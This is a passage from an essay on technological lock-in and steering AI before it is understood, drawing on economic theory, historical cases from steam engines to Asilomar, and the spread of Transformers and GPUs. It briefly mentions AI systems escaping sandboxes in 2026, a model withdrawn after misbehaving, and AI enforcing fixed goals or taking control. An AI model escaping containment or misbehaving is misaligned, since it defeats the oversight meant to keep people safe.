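Skills also accumulate around a popular technique. Computer vision specialists used to need separate training to follow language research. Now that both fields use Transformers, researchers in each can read the other's papers and borrow its methods. Knowledge of how to tune models spreads too. For example, later contest entries used the training schedule from OpenAI's model. When Transformers top the leaderboards for language, vision and speech, a new technique has to compete with one that many people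 have spent years adjusting to those benchmarks.

Researchers sometimes neglect an alternative technique for reasons other than lock-in. Biological neurons transform their inputs before adding them together, while artificial neurons add first and transform afterwards. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that few researchers copy the biological order, even though doing so would often mean changing a single line of code. Their explanation is that researchers want better performance and don't much care whether a network resembles a brain. Switching costs can hardly be the reason when the change is so small.

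Participants in a 2019 online discussion about lock-in in AI research also had trouble finding strong examples. One candidate was Python, which had become the usual language of machine learning even though stricter languages such as OCaml catch certain errors before a program runs. But it was hard to see how anyone could have changed this, or why it would matter much for safety. Another was the habit of writing reward functions by hand and patching them when they failed, instead of having models learn from people what to aim for. Libraries and textbooks might make that habit easy to keep, but the person who proposed the example expected researchers to switch quickly if a leading laboratory showed the alternative was clearly better.

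Frontier AI also differs from Arthur's model in who adopts the technology. Arthur assumes an unlimited number of small adopters who can never change their choice. In frontier AI, a handful of companies train the largest models, and they start new ones frequently. Any of them could try a different architecture in its next model and keep much of the benefit. But they would still depend on outside chip designs and software, and on staff who learned their trade on Transformers. If frontier companies are locked in, these shared resources are a more likely cause than the companies' own past decisions.

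### Whether lock-in does any harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of the claim that markets get stuck with inferior techniques. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life, but no other parting would have been better.
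- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret. People later discover that another option would have been better, but they could not have known this when they chose.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake. A better option was known, and there was some workable way to get it, at the time or since, but people did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder forms are everywhere. They argue that only avoidable mistakes count as market failure, and that writers on path dependence tend to make claims of such mistakes believable by giving examples of the milder forms. To show that a mistake was avoidable, a critic must identify a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to switch.

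They apply this test to Arthur's second example. If nobody knows the numbers in the table, choosing A is at worst unlucky. If everybody knows them, and each person's payoff depends on how many others eventually join, adopters who expect many others to join will choose B from the start. Choosing A is an avoidable mistake only if somebody knows that B is better and yet fails to profit from it. An owner of B could charge early adopters less and recover the money later. On the figures above, the owner would give up about 90 at first to establish a technique worth 1,750 to its first 100 adopters, compared with 1,450 for A. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted one step too many.) If nobody owns B, its users could agree to adopt it together, or a very large user could switch alone.

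Arthur, by contrast, warns in his abstract that foresight can make lock-in worse when people have rational expectations about what others will choose. Both can be right because these expectations are self-fulfilling. People will pick whichever technique they expect everyone else to pick, whether it is the better one or the current leader.

Videotape is the critics' favourite example. Arthur had suggested that if Sony's Betamax was technically superior, the market might have settled on the wrong format when VHS won. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS then overtook it within months because its larger cassette could record for longer. The magazine *Consumer Reports* found no consistent difference in picture quality. On this account, buyers abandoned an early leader for a rival they liked better.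 Liebowitz and Margolis also treat the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard as a myth.

Such corrections are less reliable when a technique's advantage is safety. VHS buyers enjoyed the longer recordings themselves, so RCA could make money by offering them. If a more intelligible architecture reduces the risk of a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the model, and its developer cannot charge them. In Arthur's table, that benefit would not appear in anyone's payoff. Companies might then pass over the safer technique even without increasing returns, and increasing returns would make that choice harder to reverse. Margolis and Liebowitz limit their optimism to cases where people can make voluntary deals, and a deal over safety would have to include much of the public.

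Their test is still useful for arguments about AI. Someone who thinks the field has made an avoidable mistake should be able to name a safer technique, estimate what it would cost to switch and explain how companies could do it. Liebowitz and Margolis are especially wary of claims such as that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if manufacturers had spent the 20th century improving batteries. Nobody can prove or disprove this. Nor can anyone prove or disprove that some neglected architecture would be safer and just as capable after a decade of heavy investment, although researchers can at least compare small versions of it with small Transformers.

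But the test can also be too strict as a guide to what to do next. If developers have never invested in an alternative, there will be no evidence that it is better. Cowan's central authority would sometimes try such an alternative anyway, because the information is valuable even when the trial fails. Because the authority therefore does better than a free market, Liebowitz and Margolis classify Cowan's result as an avoidable mistake. The mistake, though, is exploring too little, and avoiding it doesn't require knowing in advance which technique is better.

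### Collingridge's dilemma

Switching techniques is easiest when people know least about which technique they should want. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The social control of technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but its effects on society are still unclear. By the time they become clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that waiting seems necessary because an early technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only once people have deployed it widely.

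In Arthur's second example, a sponsor who knew the payoffs would spend 90 at the start to avoid spending 510 later. A sponsor who didn't know them would see only that B returns 4 and A returns 10, and might reasonably decide not to intervene.

One way out is to learn more early, as advocates of interpretability hope to do. Collingridge put less faith in prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage and cost little to undo. He also recommended keeping several options open. This advice matters for steering because people can follow it without understanding the technology in detail.

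Some decisions AI developers make are much easier to reverse than others. OpenAI could withdraw its long-running model from staff when it misbehaved, but Reflection can't recall Beam, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep them. For techniques, following Collingridge's advice would mean maintaining software and expertise for more than one architecture and writing safety tests that don't assume a particular way of reasoning. Arthur similarly suggested that a government could fund work on promising but unpopular techniques, but warned that exploring many unknown paths is also expensive.

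Flexibility has other drawbacks. A company that keeps two architectures going has less to spend on improving either, and a rival that commits everything to one may get ahead. Collingridge listed competition, scale and long lead times among the causes of inflexibility in mature technologies. Being able to reverse a decision easily also helps little if the mistake is catastrophic or nobody notices it.

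### How long lock-in could last

So far, AI techniques have dominated for years rather than generations. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two quick waves of change. Around 2015, deep learning largely displaced other methods in language and vision research. Transformers then replaced the leading kinds of neural network in each field. Both times, researchers gave up software and skills they had invested in because the new technique performed better. The Transformer has lasted since 2017, and Fishman and Hancox-Li think it possible, or even likely, that something else will eventually unify the field.

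In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several inventions likely to arrive within people's lifetimes could give early decisions a permanent influence. He expects events this century to settle much of what is now uncertain about how well the future goes, reducing the variance in its value by about a third. Most of that reduction would come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control.

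*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary for Forethought, gives the example of a constitution that an AI enforces. The founders would train an AI system to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then give it the power to act and store copies of its parameters in many places. As later systems learned and changed, the founders or their successors could reload the original to check that the newer ones were still faithful. This would be like asking James Madison what the US Constitution means and treating his answer as final.

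Other mechanisms would remove the usual causes of change. Rulers who never died would not have to hand power to a generation with different values. People could design the preferences of their successors, or make their own beliefs unshakeable. Once people had invented every major technology, no new one could upset the balance of power. If defenders in space had a decisive advantage over attackers, whoever first settled a star system might keep it forever. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three.

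MacAskill's founders choose the outcome and have a machine defend it, so this kind of lock-in doesn't depend on increasing returns. In Arthur's model, nobody intends the outcome, and a sufficiently better rival could still overturn it. The founders would also need to give a model a fixed goal and verify that it has it. Developers can easily copy a model's parameters exactly, but they can't yet reliably set and verify its goal.

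A reader of the summary objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might compete, and that natural selection among them could keep changing the world. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint that forecasts of people gradually losing their influence to AI include feedback that reinforces a trend but leave out the opposition the trend would provoke. Jedlička counts lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI, but expects that its course could also branch or reverse.

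Even a short lock-in could have permanent effects if it came at the wrong time. A technique might dominate for only five years, but those could be the years when people first give AI systems lasting power. The technique's replacement could then come too late to change what those systems had established.

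## Historical cases of technologies built before they were understood

Engineers and scientists have often used technologies before they could explain them. Six cases, from steam engines to genetic engineering, bear on whether developers can steer AI progress before they understand their models. In each case, it matters what people understood when the design spread, what became hard to replace, and whether anyone changed course before they could fully explain the technology.

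### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. In the meantime, engineers made the engine much more efficient by trial and error. In the 1770s John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied its parts one at a time, and roughly doubled the work that Newcomen's design got from a given amount of coal. From 1811 mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly efficiency figures for their pumping engines, much like a modern leaderboard, and average efficiency roughly tripled by the mid-1840s.

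Some of the progress on the steam engine came from understanding one part of it. James Watt worked out, without a general theory of heat, that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

Carnot's theory, in its modern form, puts a ceiling on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

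*T<sub>h</sub>* is the temperature of the steam and *T<sub>c</sub>* that of the condenser, both in kelvin. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the maximum efficiency is about 16%. With high-pressure steam at 180°C, it is about 31%. The Cornish engineers had already discovered that high pressure saved coal, but they couldn't have calculated how much more they could save. Rudolf Diesel could calculate this limit, and in the 1890s he used Carnot's theory to design a better engine. His engine of 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above the steam engines of the day. Deliberate design worked in this case, but it came late and still took years of trial and error, during which Diesel had to give up parts of his plan.

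High-pressure boilers also exploded, often on crowded American steamboats. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments in the 1830s, partly with federal money, to find out why boilers burst, and in 1852 Congress required pressure tests and regular inspections. Neither the experiments nor the inspections depended on thermodynamics. Inspectors needed to know how much pressure a boiler could take, a much narrower question than what heat is. These measures made high-pressure boilers safer without replacing them.

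### Bridges that outgrew their theory

Bridge engineers had more theory to work with. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They found that in several of the largest bridge collapses, the engineers had followed accepted practice but, by extending a proven design to larger bridges, had caused "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges became critical in the larger ones.

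A load that engineers can safely ignore on a short bridge can become significant on a longer one. Suppose a familiar load grows in proportion to a bridge's span, while a neglected one grows with the cube of the span. If the neglected load is 2% of the familiar one at 300 feet, it is 50% at 1,500 feet.

The Quebec Bridge would have had the longest cantilever span in the world, but its compression members buckled during construction in 1907. Of the 86 workers present, 11 survived, according to Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004). The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of only 42 miles per hour. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its designers had not considered how such a light, narrow deck would move in the wind.

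The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in 1879 with a train and 75 passengers on it, fits the pattern less well. It was the longest bridge in the world, but Petroski notes that none of its spans went beyond what engineers had already built. Its designer had allowed for perhaps a fifth of the wind force that struck it, and a later study of photographs suggests that loose joints had cracked under passing trains. Careless work may explain the collapse just as well as a hidden effect of scale would.

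Tacoma Narrows is also a case of lost knowledge. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied suspension bridges that the wind destroyed, and he added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to keep his own from failing the same way. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the trusses and cables. In the years before 1940, several slender bridges swayed noticeably, and engineers added cables to some of them without agreeing on where the cables should go. These engineers did analyse their bridges but left out the motion that wind could cause, so Olah's comparison of AI researchers to people who build bridges by piling up wood fits them poorly.

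AI developers run a similar risk when they extrapolate from small models. Reflection's scaling ladder predicted Beam's loss well, but a tendency too weak to notice in a model with 300 million active parameters would not have appeared in the loss curve.

Bridge design never became very entrenched, because each bridge is a new project and engineers changed their methods after every disaster. They rebuilt the Tay Bridge more heavily, turned from cantilevers to suspension bridges for the longest spans after Quebec, and put stiffening trusses on the second Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In the 1990s they acted before a collapse, when cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from cables running straight to a tower, had begun to vibrate in ways nobody fully understood. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, the cables swung by up to four feet. Engineers tried a damper on one cable, saw that it stayed still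 while the others swayed, and fitted dampers to the rest. Petroski worried that such fixes would make the profession overconfident while the aerodynamics remained unclear. The dampers still stopped the swaying, because engineers could see the problem and easily test a fix on one cable.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of islanders overexposed to radiation at about 665. Fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area.

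Writers on risk usually blame the error on lithium-7, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Nielsen (2026) gives the usual account in *Which Future?*, a talk on the dangers of superintelligence. In that account, the fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, but it produced tritium and so fed the explosion. Physicists did raise their estimate of how readily lithium-7 yields tritium more than sixfold between March and July 1954, which made the story believable. But when Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in how they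 represented the bomb's materials, and think the real reason may never be fully known.

The designers of Castle Bravo relied far less on trial and error than AI developers do. They knew a great deal of physics and had calculated the yield in advance, but their calculation was wrong. The case is therefore also a warning about deliberate design, because people can understand a device well enough to make it work and still misjudge what it will do.

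The misjudged fallout is closer to the problem of properties that nobody measures. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) points out that a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had already produced much the same contamination. The contamination drifted over open sea, and monitors seem to have taken readings only on islands, so many planners concluded there had been little fallout.

None of this slowed the spread of the design. Bravo was the first American hydrogen bomb test to use solid fuel, and it showed that such weapons would be relatively easy to deploy. The United States enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, and carried out the rest of the test series that spring. Its military chiefs rejected a pause in testing, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would break the agreement and catch up. Nine years later, public anger over Bravo helped bring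 about a treaty that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Governments could agree to the ban without explaining the unpredicted 9 megatons, but they needed visible victims and nearly a decade to reach agreement.

### Keyboards and reactors

The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in with a 1985 article. Christopher Latham Sholes developed the layout in the 1870s for a machine whose metal type bars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. Later typewriters didn't have this problem, but typists had already learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which led new typists to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of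 retraining within ten days.

In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence. They found serious faults in the Navy's comparison and discovered that Dvorak had been the Navy's own expert on such studies. In a better-controlled government trial in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further training than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Studies of finger movements gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of about 2% to 6%.

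On those numbers, most typists were right not to switch. If the new layout were 5% faster, a typist would need some 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work, to recover 100 hours of retraining. QWERTY is certainly entrenched, since almost everyone still uses it on computers that can change layout in seconds. David's critics dispute whether this has done harm, and controlled trials could settle much of that dispute because both sides cared about typing speed.

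Nuclear reactors are a more serious example, since safety was at stake. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled designs seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Submarines need compact reactors, which aren't necessarily the cheap and safe ones that power stations need, but by the time electricity companies were choosing, there was much more experience with light water than with other designs. American manufacturers then sold the first large plants at fixed prices and absorbed the losses, the sort of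 early subsidy that matters most in Arthur's model. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

Cowan reports that light water is widely thought inferior to other designs. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on it kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But the evidence for a better alternative is mixed. Britain stayed with gas cooling, and its first advanced gas-cooled plant, Dungeness B, took from 1965 to 1983 to produce any electricity. Gas-cooled reactors might have done better with the Navy's money. Light water fits Liebowitz and Margolis's description of a regrettable choice better than their description of an avoidable one, because nobody in the 1950s knew how the designs would compare.

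Entrenchment influenced how the nuclear industry pursued safety. After accidents, operators and regulators mostly added equipment and procedures to light-water reactors instead of switching to a different design. AI companies do something similar when they put monitors and filters around a model but keep its basic design. These additions can work well, but they don't show whether a different design would have needed fewer of them.

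### Containment at Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists did not know whether an ordinary laboratory bacterium carrying genes from, for example, a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume the experiments.

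*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by the meeting's organisers (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), gave "ignorance" as the reason for caution but recommended that most of the work go ahead behind barriers. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, shower on leaving and filter the exhaust air. The organisers also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off a few kinds of experiment, including those with toxin genes or highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

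*Asilomar Conference* describes how the conference's rules became the model for the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines. The agency issued its guidelines in 1976, began relaxing them at the end of 1978, and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. Evidence about the risks accumulated over the same period. In one test, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

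Scientists steered recombinant DNA research before they understood it. They slowed the work, put safeguards in place before the riskiest experiments, and promoted safer techniques. Berg and colleagues promised to share improved strains freely, which made them easier to adopt. Promoting safer techniques had the least lasting effect. The best-known weakened strain of bacteria grew slowly and was hard to work with, so researchers had little reason to keep using it once the rules no longer required it. A safer but less convenient AI technique could easily be abandoned too if only a temporary rule supported it.

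Several things made steering easier than it would be for frontier AI. Most laboratories depended on government grants, so the funder could enforce the rules. The technique had no practical applications yet, so few companies stood to lose from delay. Although biologists didn't understand the new organisms, they knew a lot about containing germs. AI developers have much less experience of containing a capable model, as the sandbox escapes and security breaches of 2026 suggest.

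### When science helps inventors

Explanations of how a technology worked helped people improve it more in some of these cases than in others. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, tested how much such explanations help using about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They noted which patents cited scientific articles and measured each patent's usefulness by the number of later patents that cited it.

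They also estimated how strongly an invention's components depend on one another. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, which stand in for components. If inventors have combined a component with many different partners, it is probably easy to combine. For each component *i*, its ease of combination is

$$E_i = \frac{\text{number of other subclasses previously combined with } i}{\text{number of previous patents in } i}$$

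and the coupling of a patent with *n* components is

$$K = \frac{n}{\sum_i E_i}$$

For example, if two components each appear in 100 earlier patents and have each been combined with 80 different components, *E* is 0.8 for both and the coupling is 1.25. If each has been combined with only five, *E* is 0.05 for both and the coupling is 20. Changing one part of a strongly coupled invention tends to disrupt the others, so the results of small adjustments are a poor guide to what will work.

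Scientific knowledge helped inventors most when they worked with strongly coupled components. Fleming and Sorenson suggest that it leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out dead ends and gives them a reason to persist after failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares science to a map. The map is more useful to a company such as Apple, which needs breakthroughs, than to one such as Dell, which uses modular parts and can manage without it.

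Lock-in depends partly on how long laboratories persist with new techniques. A laboratory might drop a good technique after a few unlucky trials, as in Cowan's model, but might continue if it had a theory of why the technique should work.

AI models appear to be strongly coupled in at least some respects, since the effect of one training stage can depend on an earlier one, as with Qwen and Llama. If such interactions are common, interpretability should be more useful to AI developers than the success of trial and error so far suggests. The patent evidence supports this only indirectly. Inventors who cite scientific articles may also have more money or talent, and citation counts measure how much others built on an invention, not how safe it was. Patents also cover finished inventions, so they leave out most of the failures that better scientific understanding would have prevented.

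### The limits of case histories

People remember the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because it fell. The George Washington Bridge, which had nearly doubled the record for the longest span nine years earlier, is still standing. Measuring the danger of stretching a proven design would require counting all the bridges that did so, including those that caused no trouble. Sibly and Walker's study began with accidents, so it could show that stretched designs are common among failures, but not how often such designs fail.

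Choosing cases after the fact also makes patterns easy to find. The major collapses in Sibly and Walker's account came about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgot what the last had learned. They offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski took it more seriously and expected another failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. None fell, and he instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed alarmingly under crowds but did not collapse. Brady reports that Petroski left out the 2007 collapse of a motorway bridge in Minneapolis because it was caused by undersized steel plates and not a new type of behaviour. Both decisions are defensible, but a cycle with such flexible rules would be hard to refute.

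The same selection affects the examples in AI debates. People cite Castle Bravo to argue that ignorance is dangerous, and the steam engine to argue that progress can't wait for theory. Six cases can show that it is possible to steer a technology before it is understood, but not how often this succeeds.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. No country gave gas-cooled reactors the head start that light-water reactors had, and no generation of typists grew up with Dvorak's layout. Asilomar comes closest to an exception, because the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed while the research continued. If strict containment had been all that prevented an epidemic, relaxing it should have led to trouble. It didn't, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated. Asilomar therefore shows how scientists can slow down under uncertainty,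 but not whether their precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real.

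## How today's AI techniques became standard

AI techniques have a shorter history than bridges or reactors, but it is better documented because researchers described most techniques in public papers as they developed them. The papers show which techniques spread, how fast, and how well anyone understood them at the time. They give much less evidence of how well competing techniques would have done with the same chips and attention.

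### Chips made for video games

Most of the ideas behind deep learning are decades old. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s, and in 1989 they used it to train convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. Most researchers did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the delay largely on the computers available at the time.

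The bulk of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j$$

The outputs of a neural network layer don't depend on one another, so a machine with thousands of simple processors can calculate them all at once. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are better suited to running complicated instructions in sequence, and limited memory bandwidth slows them down when they fetch the network's weights. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations in parallel to produce images for video games and films. In the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

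Hooker says that an idea has won the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were convenient for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. The available tools therefore favoured rule-based AI at first, and later tools helped to overturn it. Chance played a large part both times, but the later change may well have been an improvement.

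Chip companies then began designing chips for deep neural networks. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two or three years to develop, and paid off only if demand for it lasted more than three years. Designers therefore focused on operations they were sure people would keep needing, above all matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, also need other operations. Two engineers reported in 2019 that these networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Hooker concedes that nobody can tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

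*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same warning to Transformers. Chips optimised for them could hold back text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one token at a time. But researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for hardware features that aren't yet widespread, which gives manufacturers a reason to add them. Hooker describes such a case, in which removing individual unneeded weights from a network saves computation in principle, but most chips in 2020 couldn't take advantage of it. The first chips that could were already on sale. Manufacturers responded quickly because the method made ordinary neural networks cheaper to run, whereas a new chip for capsule networks would have meant investing in an unproven technique.

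### Techniques that spread before anyone could explain them

In 2015 two Google researchers, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, introduced batch normalization. The method adjusts each internal value *x* using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of that value across a batch of training examples:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Batch normalization normalizes the inputs to a network's layers, and the network can then shift and rescale the result. This made networks train faster and more reliably. The inventors argued that each layer normally has to keep adapting as the layers before it change, and that normalizing the inputs holds them steady. By 2018 their paper had over 6,000 citations and most deep learning models used the method by default. But critics had begun to point out that nobody had rigorously shown the explanation to be true, as *Exponential convergence rates for Batch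 Normalization* (2018) notes.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the idea that batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained image classifiers with batch normalization, but added random noise after each normalized layer, changing the average and spread of its outputs at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still learned almost as well as the normal batch-normalized one, and much better than the network without batch normalization. Adding the same noise to that network stopped it from learning at all.

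Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the method smooths the relation between a network's parameters and its loss. At each step, training adjusts the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss. When the relation is smoother, that direction keeps reducing the loss over a longer distance, so the training algorithm can take bigger steps. The researchers also found that several other ways of normalizing worked about as well, even though these did not hold the inputs steady. An engineer who believed the original explanation might have rejected those substitutes without trying them. The better explanation widened the choice of techniques, as advocates of deliberate design would expect, although the mistaken one had done little to slow the method's adoption.

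Gated feed-forward layers spread without even a mistaken explanation. In a plain Transformer, part of each layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* and applies a simple function *φ*. A gated layer also multiplies the input by a second matrix, *P*, and combines the two results entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = (Px)\odot\varphi(Wx)$$

A gated layer splits its numbers into two halves and uses each number in one half to scale the matching number in the other. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, tried several versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He reported better results but offered no reason for them, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) was among the later papers that confirmed the benefit, and gated layers became normal in open language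 models.

Six years later, in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still described the reasons gating helps as unclear. They offer an explanation based on the condition number, which measures how unevenly a network learns. A network with a high condition number learns some things quickly and others very slowly, and the number of training steps it may need grows roughly in proportion to the condition number. For two-layer networks trained on *n* examples with *d* input values each, they calculate that the condition number grows like *n/d* without gating but only *n/d*² with it. In their experiments, gating sped up learning but did not make models generalise better. The mathematics assumes random inputs and a simplified kind of training, so it may not explain all of the gain in a large language model.

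These two histories support the claim that developers often don't know why their techniques work, but they don't show that the field is locked into any technique. Both techniques spread because they improved results and were easy to try. Transformers use a different kind of normalization instead of batch normalization.

### From translation to most of the field

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 for translation. The leading language models of the time were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep updating a summary of it. A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the 999 before it, so much of a GPU sits idle. During training, a Transformer can process all the words in a passage at once. The design worked well for language, and it was especially well suited to the chips researchers already had.

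The Transformer displaced recurrent networks within about five years. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, had a language model classify the abstracts of 23,567 papers on processing text and other sequences. Recurrent networks fell from 43% of the papers in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while Transformers rose from zero to 47%. The share of papers that took recurrence for granted began falling in early 2016, over a year before the Transformer appeared. Researchers were already looking for alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in.

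For a while, a single model was nearly as dominant as the Transformer architecture. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) counts mentions of models in conference papers. In 2020, Google's BERT and its offshoots accounted for 55% of the mentions. By 2023, the two leading families together made up about that share, but both were also Transformers.

The Transformer also spread to other subjects. In research that applies machine learning to the sciences, convolutional networks led the growth from 2015 to 2021 and then declined. *From inference to prediction* (2026) attributes the decline to the Transformer. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) finds that the share of language researchers' papers at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% before large language models to 31% in 2025.

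Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that this unification around the Transformer makes rival architectures harder to adopt and could mislead people who use AI to answer questions in other subjects. Scientists usually trust a result more when several different methods agree on it. If every available method is a Transformer, several models may agree only because they share a weakness. A similar problem could arise when developers use one model to check another for safety.

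### How the winner changes the contest

A technique's success can also change what researchers count as success. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A gets 70% of answers right after training on a thousand examples and 80% after a million, while model B gets 60% and 95%. Which model is better depends on how much data the testers provide.

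Deep learning resembles model B. In 2012 a convolutional network won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs identified the objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Dotan and Milli argue that the contest led researchers both to adopt deep learning and to compare techniques where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. The computation used for the most prominent AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

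Dotan and Milli argue that this choice of tests has social and political consequences. Tests that reward huge datasets and computing budgets favour the organisations that have them, and give little weight to privacy and energy use. They add that deep learning typically compares better with other methods on accuracy than on robustness or interpretability. If the field had ranked models by how well people could explain them, it might have chosen differently. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a similar feedback loop, in which a benchmark and the type of model that does well on it make each other more popular.

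Researchers may still have chosen well. Large datasets already existed, and people badly wanted programs that could recognise speech and translate. But an argument from the critics of lock-in is weaker here than it was for videotape. Videotape buyers could judge for themselves whether a longer recording was worth having, and their tastes didn't depend on which format was ahead. In AI, if a technique's success changes the tests, its continued lead on those tests is weaker evidence that it is the best one available.

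### Whether research has narrowed

Lock-in should be visible in what researchers study. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) looked for signs of it in 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a public repository of scientific papers. They identified about 100,000 articles on AI and used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured the diversity of these topics in three ways, each with several settings.

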